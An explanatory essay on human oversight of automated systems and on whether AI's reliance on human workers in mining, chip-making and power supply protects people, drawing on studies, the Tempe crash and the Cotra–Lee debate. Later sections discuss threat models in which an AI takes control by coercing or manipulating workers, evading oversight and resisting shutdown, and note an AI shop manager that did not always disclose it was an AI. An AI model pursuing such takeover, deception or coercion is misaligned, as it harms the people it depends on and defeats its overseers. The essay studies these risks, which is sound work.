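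Automation can reduce accidents overall even if, as Bainbridge argues, it leaves operators less able to handle emergencies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plant run by hand has 100 emergencies a year and its operators mishandle 10% of them, causing ten accidents. Automation cuts the emergencies to five, but the operators are now out of practice and mishandle 40%, causing two accidents. If automation had only halved the emergencies, the same 40% rate would have caused 20 accidents.

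### Losing track of what the machine is doing

In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested how automation affects "situation awareness", a person's grasp of what is happening around them. They gave people a navigation task and an expert system, a program that applies a specialist's rules, to help them choose. Some people had more control over the choices than others. When the program failed and they had to decide by themselves, people with poorer awareness took longer. They had been able to see the relevant information all along, but those who had left the choices to the program understood less of what it meant. Endsley and Kiris attributed this mainly to the change from actively working on a problem to passively following the program's solution.

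Kaber and Endsley then tested ten levels of automation with 30 university students. Coloured boxes moved towards the centre of a screen at different speeds, and the students had to eliminate as many as possible before the boxes reached it. The students couldn't eliminate every box, so they had to plan. Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two, the automation cut out three times, for a minute each time. In the other two, the screen froze three times and the students answered questions about what had been on it.

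*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) found that, while the automation was working, the students got through the most boxes when they made the plans and the computer carried them out. But this arrangement made it harder to recover when the automation failed. Awareness was higher when the computer chose between the options, so automating part of the task didn't always reduce awareness.

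The evidence is mixed on whether keeping a share of the work keeps people alert, as *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* points out, though designers sometimes conclude that people should always keep one for this reason. The kind of work they keep seems to matter. Someone who may have to take over the controls probably needs to keep using them, and approving a computer's plans is a poor substitute.

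### Agreeing with a machine that is wrong

The Swedish mammography trial left open how often a radiologist would correct the software. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each image to a standard category, and gave them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had made 12 of the suggestions wrong.

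The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced did better when the suggestion was wrong, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

The experiment may exaggerate the danger because no real patient depended on the answers. But it could also understate the danger, because almost a quarter of the suggestions were wrong. That gave the radiologists far more reasons to become suspicious than someone gets from software that is wrong once in a thousand cases.

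Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken 20 hours of training in using AI and judging its answers. Each doctor worked through six written cases with advice from a chatbot. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others. If the whole difference came from the three cases with errors, their scores on those cases were about 23 percentage points lower. Every doctor had taken the training, so the trial can't show whether it helped, but it didn't stop the errors from lowering their scores.

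People can also be too sceptical of software. Endoscopists, the doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, sometimes dismiss correct alerts, according to *Artificial intelligence in advanced endoscopic imaging*. Telling overseers to be more sceptical could therefore lead them to reject more good suggestions along with the bad ones, so they need some way to tell the two apart.

They may also like handing over decisions. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, looking for signs that people might come to believe false things or let the chatbot make personal decisions for them. Fewer than one conversation in a thousand showed severe signs. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe signs got a thumbs-up more often than average. This suggests that companies can't rely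 on users to complain when they are deferring too much, though the ratings don't show that the advice was bad.

### What happens to unused skills

The most widely discussed evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, where software can draw a box on the screen around a possible polyp while the doctor examines the bowel. Budzyń and colleagues (2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) studied how doctors' unaided detection rates changed after four Polish centres started using such software routinely.

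One study compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before doctors began using AI software with 648 from the three months after. The same 19 experienced doctors did all of them without the software. They found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the colonoscopies before the change and 22.4% after it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives this six-point drop a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

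Patients were not randomly assigned to the two periods, so the patients may have differed, or detection may have changed with the season or for some other reason. Six months in one country is too little to rule this out. Budzyń's team still found a decline after adjusting for several differences between patients, so the result is worth taking seriously, but the cause isn't settled.

A newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no decline. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of the software. Experienced doctors found polyps of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of patients before using the software and 27.2% afterwards, a difference small enough to be chance. Less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they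 had the software, but lost most or all of the gain when they stopped using it.

The margin of error for the experienced Norwegian doctors runs from a 24% fall to a 12% rise in the odds of finding a polyp. The Polish estimate, a 31% fall in the odds of finding an adenoma, is outside that range, so the Norwegian study is evidence against a lasting loss of that size, though not against a smaller one.

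Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using the software with other patients, so they may have got used to waiting for the box to appear. Pedersen's team tested doctors after they had stopped using the software, when such a habit could have worn off. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have relied on it.

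Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with less and less automation. Most could still scan the instruments and control the plane by hand, even those who rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were, working out what to do next and recognising a failed instrument. Bainbridge was right to worry about both manual and cognitive skills, but the cognitive ones seem to fade sooner.

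Losing a skill weakens oversight only if the person needs that skill to notice or correct a failure. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS. A ship's officer who can't use a sextant may still be able to spot a false GPS position by comparing it with radar and a view of the coast.

### Tempe, second by second

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and one operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. The operator was streaming a television show on a phone and had looked down about six seconds before the crash.

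This timeline comes from NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | The software | The operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | 45 | Changes the label between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle"; predicts that she will stay still or move along the next lane | Looking down |
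| 1.5 | 44 | Classifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | 43 | Can no longer steer around her; starts a one-second delay before braking, with no warning | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | 41 | Sounds an alert and begins to slow gently | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | 39 | Switches off when the operator takes the wheel | Starts to steer left |

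The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

Each time the software changed Herzberg's label, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it never detected that she was crossing the road. Uber had added the one-second delay to avoid violent braking for false alarms. The operator was supposed to recognise and deal with any real emergency during that second.

Someone watching the road would probably have had enough time to stop. The car was 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the crash. Tempe police calculated that it could brake at an average of 0.92 g, which would have stopped it in about 22 metres. A driver who took one and a half seconds to react would have travelled another 30 metres before braking, leaving more than 20 metres to spare. The NTSB likewise concluded that an attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

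Anyone relying on the alert would have had no time to react, because it sounded when the car was about four metres away. Even a warning 1.2 seconds before impact, when the software first recognised the emergency, would have come too late for most people to brake.

The operator was present and had the authority to take over. The controls worked, and touching the brake or steering wheel would have switched off the software immediately. But the operator was not paying attention, and Uber had provided no warning early enough to make up for that.

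The company had also removed other protections. It had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. It had switched off Volvo's built-in automatic braking while its own software was driving. Its cameras recorded the operators, but managers rarely checked whether the operators were watching the road.

Watching a television show is a worse lapse than the wandering attention Bainbridge described, and it is fair to hold the operator partly responsible. But the NTSB called prolonged distraction a typical result of trusting automation too much, and Uber had not planned for it effectively. After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in the cars, began monitoring operators' attention in real time, and made Volvo's braking available again. It also changed its own software to keep the record of an object's movements and to brake hard even when it was too late to avoid a crash.

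### Who takes the blame?

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor safety practices and Arizona's weak oversight of testing among the contributing factors. The advocacy site Streetsblog expected Uber to escape accountability, and prosecutors did not criminally charge the company. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

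The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the nearest human operator can absorb the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Elish's cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009. In both, public attention focused more on the operators' mistakes than on the confusing systems they were using.

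The Tempe crash only partly fits this description, because the operator could probably have prevented the death. Elish's argument applies more fully to a person who had no realistic chance to act. If Uber's operator had been watching the road but had been told to wait for the alert, the law might still have treated them as the driver, even though no human could have responded in the fifth of a second that the alert left.

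In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green criticizes the rules that create such positions. He examines 41 policies that rely on people to oversee software used by governments, and argues that people mostly can't do what the policies require, because they defer to bad advice, override good advice and are poor at telling the two apart. Requiring oversight can then do harm by making a faulty system seem acceptable. For example, an agency that would struggle to defend letting software decide who gets bail can say that a judge makes the final decision, and can blame the judge if the decision turns out badly.

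Green proposes that agencies should first have to justify using the software at all. If they plan to rely on human oversight, they should have to produce evidence that people can do it, and the public should be able to review the case before the system goes into use. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act doesn't go this far, since it doesn't require developers to show by experiment that overseers catch errors.

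This seems a sensible response to studies like Dratsch's. Many of the failures have specific causes that better design can address, so they don't show that oversight never works.

### When oversight works

At American launch sites, a safety officer traditionally tracks each rocket and can destroy it if it threatens people on the ground. When the space shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, its two boosters kept flying, out of control. About 37 seconds later, the officer sent the command to destroy them.

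The officer had clear authority and didn't have to persuade the people flying the shuttle. Safety officers follow the rocket with tracking equipment that doesn't depend on its guidance system, so a guidance fault can't easily go unnoticed. They rehearse failures before a launch and have no other job during it. The flight lasts only minutes, well within the half-hour limit on attention. These conditions make good oversight possible, but a machine may eventually do it faster. Many newer rockets carry a computer that makes the decision without the officer.

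Laboratory evidence also shows that an overseer's workload matters. In 1993, Raja Parasuraman and colleagues asked people to steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while automation watched the engine gauges. People caught about 33% of the automation's failures when it was consistently reliable, and about 82% when its reliability kept changing. When they had nothing to do except check the gauges, they caught nearly all the failures, however consistent the automation was. This suggests that an overseer with two other jobs may do very little overseeing. The sessions were short, so the high detection rate among people with only one task doesn't contradict the evidence that attention fades.

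In a later experiment, handing the gauges back to people for ten minutes made them better at catching failures afterwards. Bainbridge had suggested in 1983 that operators run the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or use a simulator if that was impractical. Some operators wanted the practice, and at one plant Bainbridge knew of, managers had to be present at night to stop the staff from switching to manual control.

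Drills work best when people can't predict them. Casner and colleagues (2013) found that airline pilots responded well to emergencies presented as they were in routine training, but less reliably when the same emergencies were unexpected. A crew that passes the same engine-failure test every year may therefore have learned mostly how to pass that test.

Some failures happen too fast for even a well-trained person to stop. Bainbridge advises shutting the process down automatically if that is simple and cheap. Otherwise, people can take over if the process can safely wait a few minutes while they work out what is wrong. Failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, Bainbridge says the plant should not be built.

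A person responsible for a whole fleet can also have more time to act. During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's cars could stop by themselves while managers decided whether to suspend the service, so nobody had to intervene in an individual car within a second. The managers still decided too late to prevent long blockages.

### How to judge a position

The table applies the conditions for effective oversight to Uber's operator and the launch safety officer.

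| Condition | What to ask | Uber's operator | Launch safety officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Can this person stop the machine without permission, and without punishment for a false alarm? | Could take over at any moment | Could destroy the rocket |
| Means | Does the control work, and does it leave the machine in a safe state? | Yes, the brakes and steering worked | Yes, the command ended the flight |
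| Independent information | Can the person see a problem that the machine has missed? | Yes, by looking through the windscreen | Yes, with separate tracking |
| Attention | Is the load manageable, and does anyone check that the person is watching? | One person had to watch alone, with few checks | The officer had one task for a few minutes |
| Time | How long is it from the first visible sign to the harm, after subtracting reaction time? | Enough for someone watching, none for someone waiting for the alert | Usually enough to follow a rehearsed plan |
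| Practice | Has the person recently dealt with a failure they didn't expect? | Lack of experience was not a factor, according to the NTSB | Rehearsed before launches |

A single missing condition can make the others useless. The Waymo agent in the Austin school-bus case had authority and time but misread the scene. A programmer who has turned on automatic approval may have the skill to spot a dangerous command but never see it. A bank employee who oversees ten thousand loan decisions in an eight-hour day has less than three seconds for each.

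Small weaknesses also add up. If a person has a 90% chance of meeting each of the six conditions in an emergency, and the chances are independent, they have only a 53% chance of meeting all six.

The most direct check is to plant errors and count how many the person stops. Airports do this with X-ray screeners. Software inserts pictures of guns and knives into images of real bags and tells the screeners when they miss one. Bainbridge warned that making a computer fail on purpose could destroy operators' trust in it. The airport method avoids this because the fake problem is in the bag and the machine keeps working. A hospital could likewise add mammograms with known cancers, accompanied by deliberately wrong software advice, to a radiologist's queue, as long as it removed them before anyone contacted a patient.

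## How many people does AI's own supply chain still need?

AI systems would stop working without electricians, miners and chip-factory technicians. That dependence may protect people, though differently from a radiologist or a launch safety officer, who can catch a machine's mistake. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, concludes that "murdering all humans is suicide" for an advanced AI.

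Data centres get their electricity from a grid that people run and repair. AI Impacts estimates that GPUs, the processors most AI systems run on, last five to seven years, and replacing them takes one of the most complicated supply chains ever built. Much of the know-how is in engineers' heads, and other organisations have struggled to copy it. An AI with long-term goals would need to survive to pursue them, so it would have a reason to keep these people alive and working.

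A very capable AI might work out how to do all these jobs itself, but its survival would depend on skills it had never used. If it practised first by running a grid or a chip factory, people would probably notice. It could also try to persuade or force workers to help, though it would need a great many of them, in many countries.

One reader replied that AI Impacts makes too little effort to consider how an AI could solve these problems, which seems fair. For example, an AI with no customers left could run on a few of its chips and keep the rest as spares, so its supply might last far longer than seven years.

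### What self-sufficiency would take

The argument stops applying once AI is self-sufficient. Cotra proposed this milestone in Planned Obsolescence in January 2026. To meet it, AI systems would have to be able to keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

Under this definition, AI must be able to grow as well as survive. To survive, it would need robots to maintain power lines, cooling systems and buildings. To grow, it could at first shrink its software to fit more copies on the same chips. Eventually it would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch chips onto them, and build more data centres and power plants. In the long run, it would also have to find substitutes for scarce materials and protect itself against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

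An AI could have all these skills and still not be self-sufficient, because the robots it needs must also be deployed. Suppose it could operate robots well enough to maintain a power station, but the power company still relied on human workers and had bought no robots. If those workers died, the AI would have no way to fix a broken pump.

Cotra sees this as an advantage of the definition, because it forces people to say how fast they expect companies to adopt the technology. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the abilities existed. Heavy industry has usually been slower. Eighteen years after Rio Tinto began testing driverless trucks, people still operate most of its diggers. AI companies have more money and a stronger motive to hurry, but their suppliers include mines and power companies much like the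 ones that took decades.

### Ten years or fifty?

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. When she and Lee debated this in 2026, Lee gave it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median estimate was fifty years, and he saw a 10% or 20% chance that it would never happen.

In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra predicts that AI will be able to do AI research without people, though perhaps slowly, within a couple of years, and that about three years after that, human involvement will only hinder the research. The resulting systems would learn new skills, including those of miners and electrical engineers, from far less data than today's systems need. Most of the remaining work would be to build enough robots and put them in enough places.

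Lee thinks the robots are a much bigger obstacle. He doubts that today's mechanical hands are close to good enough, for reasons like those Brooks gives about touch. Cotra suspects that software holds humanoids back more than hardware does, as it did with self-driving cars. Binder (2026) supports her in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, arguing that people have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, so the hardware was good enough once it had a skilled operator.

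The need for repairs is harder to dismiss. A human body can work for decades and heals small injuries. Lee imagines a robot that goes back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow has worn out. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot would pay for itself in six weeks if it worked around the clock in place of someone who costs $30 an hour. That robot would save about $5,000 a week, so a weekly $5,000 repair would cancel the saving. Without people, other robots would have to do the repairs, and they would break down too.

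Lee also expects the move from a working prototype to the 100 million or billion robots he thinks AI would need to take 10 to 20 years. Cotra replies that the timeline depends on when one starts counting. Robot makers are now shipping about 50,000 humanoids a year. If annual production doubled every year, the total would pass 100 million in 11 years. If production kept growing fivefold each year, as it roughly did over the past year, that would take less than six. Lee doesn't accept that the count has started, because he doesn't think today's humanoids can do the work. But he said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would suggest he was wrong. That rise has begun, though few of these robots do ordinary work yet.

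The two also disagree about tacit knowledge, the kind that people pick up at work and rarely write down. Lee imagines everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishing but leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things such as which setting stops a particular machine from going wrong. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because it is worth a lot of money, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could recover the rest by reading, experimenting and doing the job badly at first.

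Companies have started to collect such knowledge. One AI lab offers free plumbing, electrical and heating repairs in three cities so that wearable sensors can record the work for training robots, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI lab offers free plumbing and HVAC repairs across three cities*. Household plumbing is very different from chip making, but it involves the awkward, varied repairs that robots do worst. Cotra's second answer is less reassuring than it sounds for an AI that is suddenly alone, because doing a job badly at first is workable only if the power stays on while the AI learns.

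Lee's point about scattered sites, such as the mine in Chile, also suggests that human work won't end quickly. Somebody has to climb telephone poles to replace cables and crawl under buildings to connect them. Cotra asked whether AI might manage with millions of robots and only thousands of people. Lee thought not, because even if each site needed only a few people, there are an enormous number of sites.

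The remaining disagreement is about incentives. Lee wonders whether removing the last people from a chip factory would be very profitable if it didn't increase the factory's output. Cotra and the moderator, Clara Collier, answer that AI companies want far more chips than existing factories can supply, and that a shortage of trained staff makes new factories hard to build. That is a good reason to automate most of the work, but Lee expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of a job with specialised machines, hire someone for the rest, and expand.

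Binder thinks that a few tasks that still need people would do little to limit growth. If people still had to do one task in 20, he argues, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers. Binder is asking how fast an economy could grow with people still in it, so his argument is compatible with Lee's. Even after growing twentyfold, that economy would stop if everybody died, because nobody would be left to do the remaining task.

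Recent progress supports Cotra's view of how fast robots will learn. Lee has the stronger argument about the last few per cent of automation, because businesses can profit for years from an almost automatic process, while self-sufficiency requires total independence from people. Cotra also allows for a route without humanoids, in which a superintelligent AI directs laboratory work to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee thinks this could take decades even with very capable AI. No deployment record provides evidence for either view of this route.

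### From the mine to the server room

Cotra guesses that today's AI needs tens of millions of people, and Lee didn't object. Nobody seems to have counted them. Cotra wants someone to map the whole chain and track how the number changes. Globaia's online atlas maps 394 sites in AI's physical supply chain and identifies 32 "chokepoints", stages where a single company, country or site controls most of the world's supply.

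**Mining.** The world's mines employ roughly 21 million people, according to the International Labour Organization, but there is no clear way to say how many of them work for AI, since the copper they dig up goes into houses and cars as well as data centres. Binder puts mining at only about 1% of output and concludes that even large increases in its cost would barely slow an automated economy. Losing the miners altogether would be more serious. In September 2024, Hurricane Helene flooded Spruce Pine, North Carolina, and closed the mines that supply most of the very pure quartz for the crucibles in which manufacturers melt silicon. The mines reopened within weeks and chip makers got by on their stocks, but those stocks would not have lasted for years.

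**Chip making.** TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the advanced chips for AI, employs more than 80,000 people. Vehicles on overhead rails already carry the silicon wafers around its factories, so its technicians and engineers spend their time adjusting processes, tracing defects and repairing equipment. ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, employs more than 40,000 people, and some of its engineers work in customers' factories to keep the machines running. In 2023, TSMC delayed its first factory in Arizona by a year because it couldn't find enough skilled people to install the equipment, and it sent technicians from Taiwan. The delay supports Lee's claim that the knowledge is hard to move and Cotra's claim that automating it would be worth a lot.

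**Construction.** *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that each megawatt of new data centre capacity takes about 5 person-years of on-site work. New power generation takes another 6 per megawatt, and transmission 0.05. A one-gigawatt data centre with a matching amount of new generation would therefore need about 11,000 person-years, or 5,500 people working for two years. The per-megawatt figures are rough because CSIS set them as inputs to its model and did not measure them on building sites.

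Electricians are especially important. CSIS estimates that they work about 1,800 hours per megawatt, compared with 200 to 400 in an ordinary office building, because the wiring has to carry much more power and include backups. It expects AI to require 63,000 to 140,000 extra skilled workers in the United States by 2030, depending on how long the boom lasts.

**Power.** American companies that generate, transmit and distribute electricity employ roughly 400,000 people. A data centre that drew one gigawatt all year would use about 0.2% of the country's electricity, which corresponds to around 800 of those workers. This estimate excludes the people who produce and deliver gas for power stations. The number also depends on the kind of power station, since a large nuclear reactor employs several hundred people and a gas plant of similar size employs a few dozen.

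Goldman Sachs estimates that the United States will need about 760,000 more power and grid workers by 2030 (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman sees an AI bottleneck that can't be vibe-coded away*). About 207,000 of them would do specialised work on power lines and substations, which takes three or four years to learn. Goldman's figure is much higher than CSIS's, probably because CSIS counts only the extra skilled workers that AI requires on top of normal growth. Neither estimate shows how many people it takes to keep the existing grid running.

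**Data centre upkeep.** In 2024, the Virginia legislature's audit commission reported that a typical 250,000-square-foot data centre employed about 50 people full-time, compared with up to 1,500 on site at the height of construction. The permanent staff replace failed parts, maintain the cooling and backup generators, and guard the building.

Building AI's infrastructure takes far more people than running it, but losing the people who run it would affect AI sooner. Existing data centres would keep running if every construction worker stayed at home, though AI's growth would slow. If the grid's operators and repair crews stayed at home, a storm or an equipment fault could cut off a data centre within days. Its backup generators would then run only until the diesel ran out, so the data centre could lose power years before its chips wore out.

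The number of people AI needs therefore depends on how long it has to keep running. A few hundred thousand might keep much of its power on for a week. Over ten years, AI would also need miners, chip makers and builders, along with the people who feed them, treat them when they are ill and train their replacements. Collier pointed out in the debate that chips and energy are hard to separate from the rest of the economy. Cotra's estimate of tens of millions could be far too low if the count includes farmers and teachers.

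### Working on an AI's instructions

Most of these workers currently know what they are doing and why. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a Forethought research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, describes how that could change. They expect industry to grow in three stages once AI can do most mental work.

The first stage is AI-directed labour. People doing physical work wear cameras and microphones so that an AI can advise each of them in real time. The AI also plans whole factories and coordinates large projects. In the second stage, robots take over the physical work, including building more robots. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots could then double in about a year, compared with six years for the latest doubling. The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build things and copy themselves. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days, which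 Davidson and Hadshar take as evidence that small, complex machines might eventually do the same.

AI-directed labour comes first because it needs only better software. Davidson and Hadshar guess that it could raise physical output about tenfold:

2 (better workers) × 3 (better-run firms) × 2 (more manual workers) = 12, or roughly 10

The first factor comes from studies in which a firm's best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average worker. The second comes from the gap between the best firms and the average firm, and the third assumes that many office workers switch to manual jobs. Davidson and Hadshar call the note rough, and the threefold gain from better-run firms looks optimistic because the best firms often have better machines as well as better managers. Workers who get advice through an earpiece may still be using old machines. Even a doubling of output would matter,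 because it could happen without new robots.

AI-directed labour weakens the argument that AI's dependence on people protects them, because the work still needs a person but no longer needs any particular person's knowledge or agreement. An experienced grid engineer can recognise a dangerous instruction and refuse it, and is very hard to replace. Someone following spoken directions to turn a valve may not know what the valve does, and if they refuse, anyone else who can reach it can turn it instead.

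Lee thinks an AI could run a whole society this way at least a decade before robots could do everything people do, if tens of millions of people were willing. He hopes they wouldn't be. Cotra worries about what happens as the number needed falls. Tens of millions of people would be hard to control in secret, but if AI needed only a few thousand, coercing them or finding volunteers might be enough.

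### Shops and errands

A few people already work for AI managers. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI by letting it run real businesses, leased a shop in San Francisco and gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and instructions to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and interviewed job applicants by phone. It offered some of them a job after one call of 5 to 15 minutes, and didn't always tell applicants it was an AI. These details come from The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, which also reports that the shop hadn't made a profit by August 2026.

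People still played a large part in the dismissal mentioned in the title. An employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Luna had lost track of its own attendance policy. Andon Labs told it to look up the policy and consider whether the employee was still suitable. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Andon Labs is also the legal employer and guarantees the staff's pay.

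The loss of authority was more real for the shop's staff. When two visitors from a Boston hospital tried to buy mugs in June, Luna was offline, and the employee couldn't accept any form of payment because nobody had authorised it. The visitors spent about two weeks sorting out the purchase by email.

Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm with an AI manager called Mona, which ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode (Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*). The baristas had no say in the order, but they knew enough about cooking eggs to see the problem. Workers directed by an AI can still catch mistakes as long as they understand the job better than the AI does, and that advantage will shrink as the AI improves. Lichtenberg (2026), in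 *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that the café passed an inspection by Sweden's labour authorities.

Errands are closer to the case that worries Cotra, because the person doing one may never learn its purpose. RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents advertise tasks and pay people to do them. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* reports that one agent helping to run a convention detected that beer was running low and paid someone to deliver more.

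There is less of this work than the publicity suggests. RentAHuman advertises more than 787,000 profiles of people. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined all the listings that a search of the site and a smaller competitor returned on 31 May, and found 779 that offered a task. Just under half involved physical action. Only 72 came from accounts labelled as agents or bots, under 20 names, while 676 came from accounts labelled as human. The labels may be wrong, since users or the sites supply them. More than half of the 779 listings had already been cancelled, and the study did not track whether anyone completed the others. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a reporter who tried the site soon after it opened earned nothing.

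AI agents can hire people and occasionally do, but most of the demand on the best-known site seems to come from people. The arrangement could become dangerous even while it is small. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) warns that such sites would need to detect harmful combinations of harmless-looking steps. One person might rent a storage unit, another collect a delivery and a third plug in some equipment, without any of them knowing about the others. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) points out that no legal system recognises an AI agent as a person, so it may also be unclear who is responsible.

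### What dependence on people doesn't prevent

If AI's supply chain needs 50 million people, which would fit Cotra's guess, it needs about 0.6% of the world's population. Many others support those workers, but a disaster could still kill a very large number of people without cutting off the power, so an AI's dependence on people gives it, at most, a reason not to kill everyone.

That reason applies only to an AI that wants to survive and judges its own abilities correctly. AI Impacts accepts that an AI without long-term goals might not care about surviving, but adds that such an AI would also have less reason to seize power. An AI that overestimated its skill at running a grid might go ahead anyway and then fail. The argument also doesn't apply to a person who uses AI to design a weapon, since that person may not care what happens to the data centres.

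Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, hypothesised at first that people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread for AI to wipe out, as one of them explains in Scientific American. According to The Sociable, they concluded that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the aim of doing so, access to key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people, and the ability to keep running without human maintainers. Dependence on people rules out only the last of these, and an AI with the other three could still do enormous damage.

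An AI could also take control and keep people working. Rulers have always depended on farmers, soldiers and labourers, and many have controlled them anyway. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take and keep control of the world while people still did key physical jobs, and could become self-sufficient afterwards by manipulating or coercing some of those people. She therefore argues against waiting for self-sufficient AI before introducing safeguards. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* similarly compares AI to a huge and growing population of skilled people on another planet, who would be a threat even if they could reach Earth only through the internet.

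The 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that current systems couldn't cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Axios says AI would first have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, getting into real-world systems and resisting attempts to shut it down. An AI could learn to do all of that while people still ran every mine and power station.

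## What would be lost if these positions disappeared?

Workers in mines and power stations have some protection because other people need what they produce. Their jobs also give them the power to see a problem first-hand, stop a process, repair it or run it by hand, refuse an order, and tell outsiders what is going on. Job descriptions rarely mention these powers, so an employer can automate a job without considering them.

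Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot in Vietnam, used his position in several ways to intervene in a massacre in March 1968. Flying over the village of My Lai, he saw American soldiers killing unarmed people. He landed between the soldiers and a group of villagers, told his crew to shoot the soldiers if they opened fire, got other pilots to fly the villagers out, and reported the killing to commanders, who ordered a halt. The public learned of the massacre in 1969, after Ron Ridenhour, a soldier who had heard about it from others, wrote to members of Congress.

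An uncrewed helicopter might have recorded more than Hugh Thompson saw at My Lai, but the recording would have helped only if someone willing to intervene was watching it. The massacre also shows how unreliable people can be. Every soldier in the village could have refused to shoot, but only a few did, and others in the company killed several hundred people.

| Power | Who has it now | What else could supply it |
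|---|---|---|
| Seeing a problem first-hand | Nurses, drivers, repair crews, soldiers | Cameras and sensors, if someone independent can check the recordings |
| Stopping a process | Pilots, launch safety officers, programmers who approve commands | Automatic cut-outs; a stop control that an outside body holds |
| Repairing it or running it by hand | Technicians, line crews, crane operators | Spare equipment; a second automated system that shares nothing with the first |
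| Refusing an order | Soldiers, police, officials, engineers | Software that rejects unlawful instructions; a rule that several people must agree |
| Telling outsiders | Almost anyone on the staff | Inspectors; logs that go straight to a regulator |

Cameras can already do much of the monitoring, often better than people, but someone has to review the footage. Uber's cameras filmed its test operators, but managers rarely checked the recordings. Informing outsiders is harder to automate because a log contains only what its designer chose to record. For example, Presto's published figures left out its workers abroad who took orders.

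These powers also require different numbers of people. One employee can expose a scandal, but running a plant by hand may take hundreds. The Philips shaver factory has enough staff that someone could report a danger, but far too few to assemble shavers by hand.

### How Ukrainian crews got the power back

Manual fallback is the ability to keep a service running by hand when its automation fails or someone switches it off. Three Ukrainian electricity companies needed it on 23 December 2015. *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* (Sobczak and Behr, 2016) describes operators watching helplessly that afternoon as cursors moved across their screens. Hackers had taken over the control software and were using it to cut off substations. They had also changed the passwords, so the operators couldn't log back in.

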